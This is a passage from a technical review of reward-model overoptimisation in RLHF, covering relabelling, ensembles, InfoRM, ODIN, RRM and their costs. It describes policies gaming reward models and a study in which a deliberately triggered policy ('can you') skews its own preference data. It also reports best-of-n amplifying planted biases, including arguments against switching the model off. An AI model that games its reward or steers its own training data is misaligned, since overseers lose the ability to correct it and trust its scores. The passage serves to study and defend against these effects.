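Suppose the gold model gives half the responses a score of −1 and the other half +1, while the proxy gives three quarters of them −0.58 and one quarter 1.73. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither statistic distinguishes them. With ℓ = 1, however, MMD² is about 0.12, because the proxy has a small group of unusually high scores.

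The MMD was low when the policy's outputs resembled the responses in the reward model's training data. It rose again at high KL divergences in every round, and fastest in the first. It therefore showed mismatches that the average scores did not.

A low MMD does not guarantee a good policy. With only the newest labels, the MMD stayed low throughout the fourth round, but gold scores were lower than with all the data. The MMD also doesn't compare scores response by response, so it would be zero if the proxy gave its high scores to the wrong responses but in the right proportion.

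### What remained after four rounds

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted that new labels would reduce the errors that appear when a policy leaves the training distribution, but not the effect of selecting on noise. The results are consistent with this prediction, although the experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

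Repeated retraining may never converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it, then retraining it on that policy's responses, gives back the same reward model. Existing theory guarantees steady convergence to a stable model under certain conditions. One condition, which PPO generally does not satisfy, is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. In the earlier length example, a policy that moved 100 tokens per unit of slope alternated between two lengths forever.

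### Limits of the comparison

After the first round, every option in the experiment includes relabelling, so the results show what an ensemble or a weight average adds to relabelling, but not how either performs without it.

Wolf and colleagues' ensembles also differ from those of Coste and colleagues, whose members were all trained on the same data. Wolf and colleagues combined models from different rounds, including early ones that had never been trained on the newest policy's outputs. A weak result for such an ensemble is little evidence of how five new models trained on all the labels would perform together, which Wolf and colleagues did not test.

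The simulation tests relabelling in its best case, because the gold model both supplied every label and judged the results. The labels therefore could not become less reliable as the policy changed, as human labels can.

### Later tests with larger models

Bukharin and colleagues later tested part of this comparison with larger models, using 8-billion-parameter policies and reward models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They compared two ensemble rules, the mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, with a reward model retrained on responses that an attacker had found. The retrained model did at least as well as both ensembles in the simulation and gave the most stable training with human preference data. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so ordinary accuracy was again a poor measure of robustness.

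This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that better training data helped more than combining models. Another data-based method in the same tests was also highly competitive. It adds pairs that compare a response with one written for a different prompt.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that updates the policy and the reward model in each round, starting from Llama 3 8B. It trains the reward model on comparisons between the policy's outputs before and after an update. The method beat other iterative methods on two chat benchmarks while using only two thirds of the data to train the policy. The other third went to the reward model, where it appears to have been more useful than it would have been for the policy.

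Relabelling can also make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy's outputs affect what the next reward model learns. Ordinary policy training optimises only the current score, without accounting for this influence. In a numerical simulation of 4,000 rounds, each round added 5 new samples to a store that kept the latest 50. The policy approached the best possible output, then drifted away from it. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and larger reward models improved the outcome substantially.

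Their remedy rewards outputs whose scores rose in the latest retraining and penalises those whose scores fell. In its simplest form, the reward becomes

r_new + γ(r_new − r_old).

A falling score suggests that the old model overrated the response and that the new one may still overrate it. In the length example, the last two lines have slopes of 0.2 and 0.1, so γ = 1 gives a slope of 0.1 + (0.1 − 0.2) = 0, which removes the remaining push towards longer responses.

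Gauthier and colleagues tested a version for preference pairs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy over 500 rounds. On 817 questions, a language-model judge preferred this version's answers 242 times and those from ordinary retraining 201 times, and called 374 ties. A version that also used the simulated labeller's preferences when choosing responses won 440 to 256, but a developer would have to pay for those extra judgements. The experiment did not compare either version with a policy trained on a frozen reward model, so it does not show that relabelling is worse than doing nothing.

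The largest of these projects is commercial. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat model, which used reward models with 70 billion parameters. Meta collected new human comparisons as the model changed and restarted fine-tuning from Llama 3.1 for each version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement, the project's aim.

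Version 12 was the exception. In 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's. Successful versions had win rates of 50–65%. On internal prompts, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. The share of users who engaged hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The project did not compare defences, but it shows that overoptimisation can return after many rounds of human labelling, even with large reward models.

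Reward models that write out their judgements do not avoid the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating of 803 when trained against a fine-tuned reward model that reasons before scoring, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the same kind of reward model without fine-tuning was rated 542 at that step.

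### What each defence costs

Policy training usually takes far more compute than reward-model training. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, training one 8-billion-parameter reward model took 32 A100-hours and training one policy took 192. Using five reward models instead of one would raise the total from 224 hours to 352, not counting the extra scoring. Four rounds of relabelling, with the policy restarted each round, would take 896 hours and would also require more labels. Their own method took 672 hours, including 384 to train the attackers.

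Memory can be a tighter limit for an ensemble. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten separate reward models built on Gemma 2B took up about 90 gigabytes of storage, while ten scoring layers on one frozen copy of Gemma 2B took up 9.34 gigabytes. Importance weighting needs no extra models in memory, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* emphasises that it needs no new samples or labels either.

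In the table, k is the number of models combined, R the number of rounds or stages, and N the number of labels per round. Memory and scoring passes are those used by reward models during policy training, and new labels are those beyond the first N.

| Defence | Reward-model training runs | Models in memory | Scoring passes per response | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
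| Ensemble of separate models | k | k | k | None |
| Ensemble with a shared backbone and separate scoring layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Ensemble with separate adapters | 1 full run, k small ones | 1, plus k adapters | k | None |
| Feature-distance penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Weight averaging | k | 1 | 1 | None |
| Importance weighting | R | 1 | 1 | None |
| Adversarial training, two rounds | 3, plus a second model for the search | 1 | 1 | None |
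| Relabelling, newest reward model | R | 1 | 1 | (R − 1)N |
| Relabelling, weight average across rounds | R | 1 | 1 | (R − 1)N |
| Relabelling, ensemble across rounds | R | Up to R | Up to R | (R − 1)N |

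## Biases in the preference data that every reward model learns

Ensembles, weight averaging and importance weighting reuse the original preference labels, and relabelling usually adds more from the same kind of labeller. If labellers consistently favour long answers, flattery or a particular format, a reward model that fits their labels well will give higher scores to the same things.

### Random mistakes and consistent preferences

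Suppose that labellers prefer the better of two responses with probability p, and that a fraction e of the labels then flips at random. The better response now wins with probability

e + (1 − 2e)p.

With e = 0.25, a rate of 73% falls to 61.5%, and the score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 1 to about 0.47, but the ranking doesn't change. A reward model may also memorise some of the flipped labels, but averaging reduces that error, as explained earlier.

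Suppose labellers treat every list as if it were 0.5 points better than it is. Between a list and an equally good paragraph, they choose the list 62% of the time. A reward model that fits their labels perfectly gives every list a bonus of 0.5. Collecting more of these labels only makes the estimate of the bonus more precise. Every member of an ensemble learns the same bonus, and new labels from the same people have the same bias.

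Policy training amplifies the bonus. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. If 20% of the SFT model's responses are lists, and they are no better or worse than the rest, their share rises to 97%.

A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that no labeller prefers. Suppose the better response in every labelled pair happens to be a list and the worse one is not. The labels then fit a reward for quality, a reward for lists, or any mixture of the two. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses such a perfect correlation to prove that ordinary training cannot always distinguish a feature that caused the preference from one that merely accompanied quality. An ensemble may not reveal the problem, because its members can all learn the same mixture. If a linear model starts with equal weights on two perfectly correlated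 features of the same size, both weights receive the same gradient, so every run ends with half the reward on each.

### How a policy can bias its own preference data

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how the policy itself can create this correlation. Labellers usually compare the policy's own responses, and their labels record which response they preferred but not why. If an unwanted feature appears mainly in the policy's better responses, the responses containing it win most comparisons, and the reward model learns to reward the feature. This alignment tampering can happen even if the policy has no awareness of its training.

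To test the effect, they built such a policy by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half of the policy's responses were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the topic, and the rest were unhelpful and harmful and did not mention "AI".

The researchers sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked each set of four for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When 20 people chose the best and worst responses to about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

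Given two responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of 1,000 similar pairs.

PPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. DPO had the same effect. Best-of-n sampling raised the share from 20% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16, at a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats, and GPT-4.1 judged that quality improved too. Best-of-n also amplified nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and arguments against switching the model off.

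The effect occurred even without the trigger phrase. When the policy gave both kinds of response to all prompts, best-of-16 raised the share mentioning "AI" from 45.4% to 97.2%. When responses with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, the share still rose, from 11.0% to 33.2%, but it did not rise when they were no better.

An unbiased reward model could not prevent the increase in responses containing "AI". Hahm and colleagues tried four strong reward models from other developers. When two versions of a response had similar content, these models mostly scored the one without "AI" higher. Best-of-n still selected more responses with "AI", because this policy's good responses tended to contain the word.

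To isolate the effect of the preference data, the researchers trained reward models on the same pairs and used them with two policies in which "AI" had no link to quality. By the checkpoint with the highest win rate, PPO had raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" in both policies. For Qwen3-4B the share was 10.0% before training and 21.4% after it, and for Llama 3.2 3B it was 11.0% before and 15.0% after. These increases are much smaller than the original one, but they show that biased preference data can affect a policy even when that policy did not produce the data.

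The dataset in this experiment had too few pairs in which the better response lacked the word. The experiment is not mainly about distribution shift, since the labels covered the original policy's own responses. The labellers also judged quality as instructed, so the labels were not wrong in the ordinary sense. However, the policy was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such links by itself.

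### Separating length from quality

If developers know which feature to distrust and can measure it, they can train the reward model to score it separately. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this for length. Their reward model has two scoring layers on one network, which give a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two scores has to fit the preference labels, and training also minimises

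|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the response's length in tokens and ρ is the correlation across a training batch. This term reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L follows length exactly and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. Another term pushes the weights of the two layers to be perpendicular. Policy training then uses only r_Q.

For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 22,000 human comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the rejected response was longer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. That is still worse than guessing, so removing the overall correlation did not make the reward model reliable on good short answers.

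GPT-4 rated policies trained on r_Q above policies trained on an ordinary reward when both had the same average length of 210 tokens or more. Eight students who compared some of the responses also preferred those from the r_Q policies. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from an ordinary reward helped less.

This approach can also discard useful information. In the earlier example where true quality depends only on length, r_L would account for the whole reward, leaving nothing for r_Q to measure. Chen and colleagues tested their method only on length and left other biases to future work.

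### Limiting the information in the reward

The developers do not need to name a bias in advance to use the method of Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*. Their reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, then calculates the reward from that list alone. The network chooses a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number and draws the number at random from that normal distribution. Training penalises the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, which for one number is

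½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²).

A number that carries no information about the response has μ = 0 and s = 1, so its penalty is zero. With μ = 1 and s = 0.5, the divergence is about 0.82 nats. Training therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty. This constraint is called an information bottleneck.

A bottleneck is well suited to filtering out random labelling mistakes, because a detail that explains one flipped label improves only one prediction and is rarely worth keeping. A preference for long answers may improve thousands of predictions, so the bottleneck is more likely to keep it. Miao and colleagues present the method as a way to remove features irrelevant to human preferences, but relevance is measured during training only by how well a feature predicts the labels.

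In a gold-model simulation with 25% of the labels wrong, the gold score kept rising under InfoRM, while an ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation. The researchers also trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. The table gives InfoRM's win and loss percentages; the rest are ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
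|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 49.0 – 19.5 | 44.3 – 11.4 | 38.5 – 26.3 | 68.6 – 9.8 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 43.1 – 23.8 | 49.3 – 15.9 | 37.3 – 24.9 | 61.4 – 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 – 25.5 | 49.3 – 12.2 | 30.3 – 29.2 | 63.1 – 18.3 |

InfoRM won every comparison, but its lead over WARM almost disappeared on AlpacaFarm, whose prompts came from outside the reward model's training data. GPT-4 may also share some of the labellers' biases. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), keeps the combination of preference loss and bottleneck penalty.

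The bottleneck also provides a warning sign of overoptimisation during policy training. Miao and colleagues group the policy's responses into clusters and measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response. They then sum these distances, weighting each by the number of responses in its cluster. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the sum jumped between steps 600 and 700 as outliers appeared. GPT-4 judged many of these outliers to be overoptimised, for example because they were repetitive or excessively cautious. The measure requires InfoRM's internal representation, and computing it involves some delay while the policy answers test prompts.

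### Adding responses to other prompts

Liu and colleagues change the training data instead. Their method, RRM, combines each labelled pair with two other pairs chosen at random. This gives six responses and 15 possible comparisons for the original prompt:

- In one comparison, both responses answer the prompt, and the original label stays.
- In eight, only one response answers the prompt, and that response wins.
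- In six, neither response answers the prompt, and the result is a tie.

Suppose that 60% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones are lists. In the eight comparisons with a single relevant response, lists make up half of the winners and half of the losers on average, so rewarding lists does not help predict these labels. The same is true of any feature that does not depend on the prompt, so developers don't have to identify the feature.

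The researchers tested RRM on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, starting with 700,000 preference pairs. They added only pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, bringing the total to 2.4 million examples. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are against GPT-4 and corrected for length.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, overall | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench accuracy, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
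| RewardBench accuracy, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, DPO policy | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, best-of-64 | 40.5% | 62.8% |

A DPO policy trained with ODIN reached 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2, so correcting for length alone could produce much of the improvement. RRM works best when the bias comes from a feature unrelated to the content. In one test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred training responses. Best-of-n sampling was less likely to select responses with this opening when it used RRM than when it used an ordinary reward model.

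Adding pairs in which a relevant answer beats a response borrowed from another prompt does not remove biases among relevant answers. The original pairs stay in the dataset, so if labellers prefer lists when both responses answer the prompt, the data still contain that preference. Flattery is even harder to remove this way. Agreeing with a user's stated opinion depends on the prompt, so a flattering answer will usually count as relevant and beat the borrowed response.

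*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a more targeted version, in which a language model writes the new training pairs. Developers guide the writing with a causal graph of answer attributes, so they must decide in advance which attributes should affect the reward.

### Measuring how well a response fits its prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, divide a response into content that follows from the prompt's intention and content that is independent of it. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. Each training prompt has four responses, and the content they share is the most useful for this reconstruction. The reconstruction error s is small when a response closely reflects its prompt.

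The reward model then learns from human preferences with the loss

−log σ((r⁺ − r⁻) + k(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected responses and k sets the strength of the correction. The result is approximately the ordinary reward minus ks. If both responses have the same error, the correction disappears.

The decoder gave the original response a lower error than a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it gave the preferred response a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. The decoder measures how closely a response reflects its prompt, so all information about quality must still come from the labels.

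For a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the researchers' adaptation of RRM. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it reached 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. In best-of-8 sampling, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%. The result was clearer in a test of longer and shorter versions of the same answers, where the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favoured one length about three quarters of the time and the new one was almost evenly split.

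Developers don't have to name a bias for this method either, but they have to assume that the bias is independent of the prompt. A false answer can still be relevant, and an answer that mostly repeats the prompt could have a very low error. The method can also penalise a proper refusal of a harmful request, because the refusal doesn't do what the prompt asks. Lu and colleagues switch off the correction in extreme cases, but accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

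### Robust reward models under alignment tampering

Hahm and colleagues trained WARM, InfoRM and RRM on preference data from their artificial policy. In the table, the bonus is the average difference in reward between similar responses with and without "AI", divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The last two columns give the highest values that PPO reached.

| Reward model | Scores "AI" version higher | Bonus for "AI" | Responses with "AI" | Win rate |
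|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 0.36 | 100% | – |
| WARM | 96.8% | 0.66 | 100% | Over 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.50 | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.15 | 67% | 70% |

WARM made the preference for "AI" more consistent, and its policy adopted the word fastest. The bonus for the word was 0.64 points, against 0.61 in the ordinary model, but WARM's other scores varied less, so its bonus was larger when divided by the standard deviation. This fits the earlier simplified model of weight averaging, in which a shortcut that every run learns keeps its full weight while less consistently learned features shrink. The experiment did not test that explanation directly.

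InfoRM and RRM slowed the spread of the word "AI", but their policies also improved less over the original policy (a 50% win rate means no improvement). InfoRM gave "AI" a larger relative bonus than the ordinary reward model did, so its policy probably used the word less because it learned less overall. Only RRM reduced the bonus. Even after RRM added its extra pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 10.32% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 4.11%. In best-of-n sampling, all three methods selected more responses with "AI" as n increased.

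Relabelling did not help much more. In each of four further rounds, the researchers collected responses to 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the resulting pairs to the earlier data. They then retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from its original parameters. Use of the word spread more slowly in the fourth round of policy training and much less in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly.

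The new labels diluted the bias but added almost no counterexamples. The share of pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned "AI" fell from 41.21% to 16.88%, but because the dataset had tripled in size, the number of such pairs rose from about 2,100 to 2,600. The number in which only the rejected response mentioned "AI" stayed at about six. Most new pairs had the word in both responses, so they provided no evidence about whether mentioning it made a response better.

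### Errors that need better labels

When the labels fit two explanations equally well, the deciding information has to come from elsewhere, and the best source depends on the error.

In the alignment-tampering experiment, the developers could have kept GPT-4.1 as the labeller but needed to give it different comparisons. It already preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4% of similar pairs. At that rate, about 11 comparisons would typically be enough to show that the word was not an advantage, though training a reward model would take more. Developers could ask a language model to rewrite responses with and without a suspicious feature, then have labellers compare the two versions, but they must first notice the feature. It may not have to be common in the data to cause a bias, since Hahm and colleagues saw the bias grow under best-of-n when only 5% of the preference pairs linked "AI" to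 quality.

If labellers favour an irrelevant feature, comparing matched versions will expose the preference but not correct it. Chen and colleagues note that relabelling works only if developers can control such biases. Developers can give labellers clearer instructions, use different labellers, or remove the feature from the reward, as ODIN does for length. Removing the feature overrides the labellers' judgement, so developers need an independent reason to think it is wrong.

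Addressing the persuasive false answers and uninformative summaries described earlier also requires better labels. A more robust reward model can help with random mistakes and with some features that are independent of the prompt, but it cannot supply judgements that are missing from the labels.
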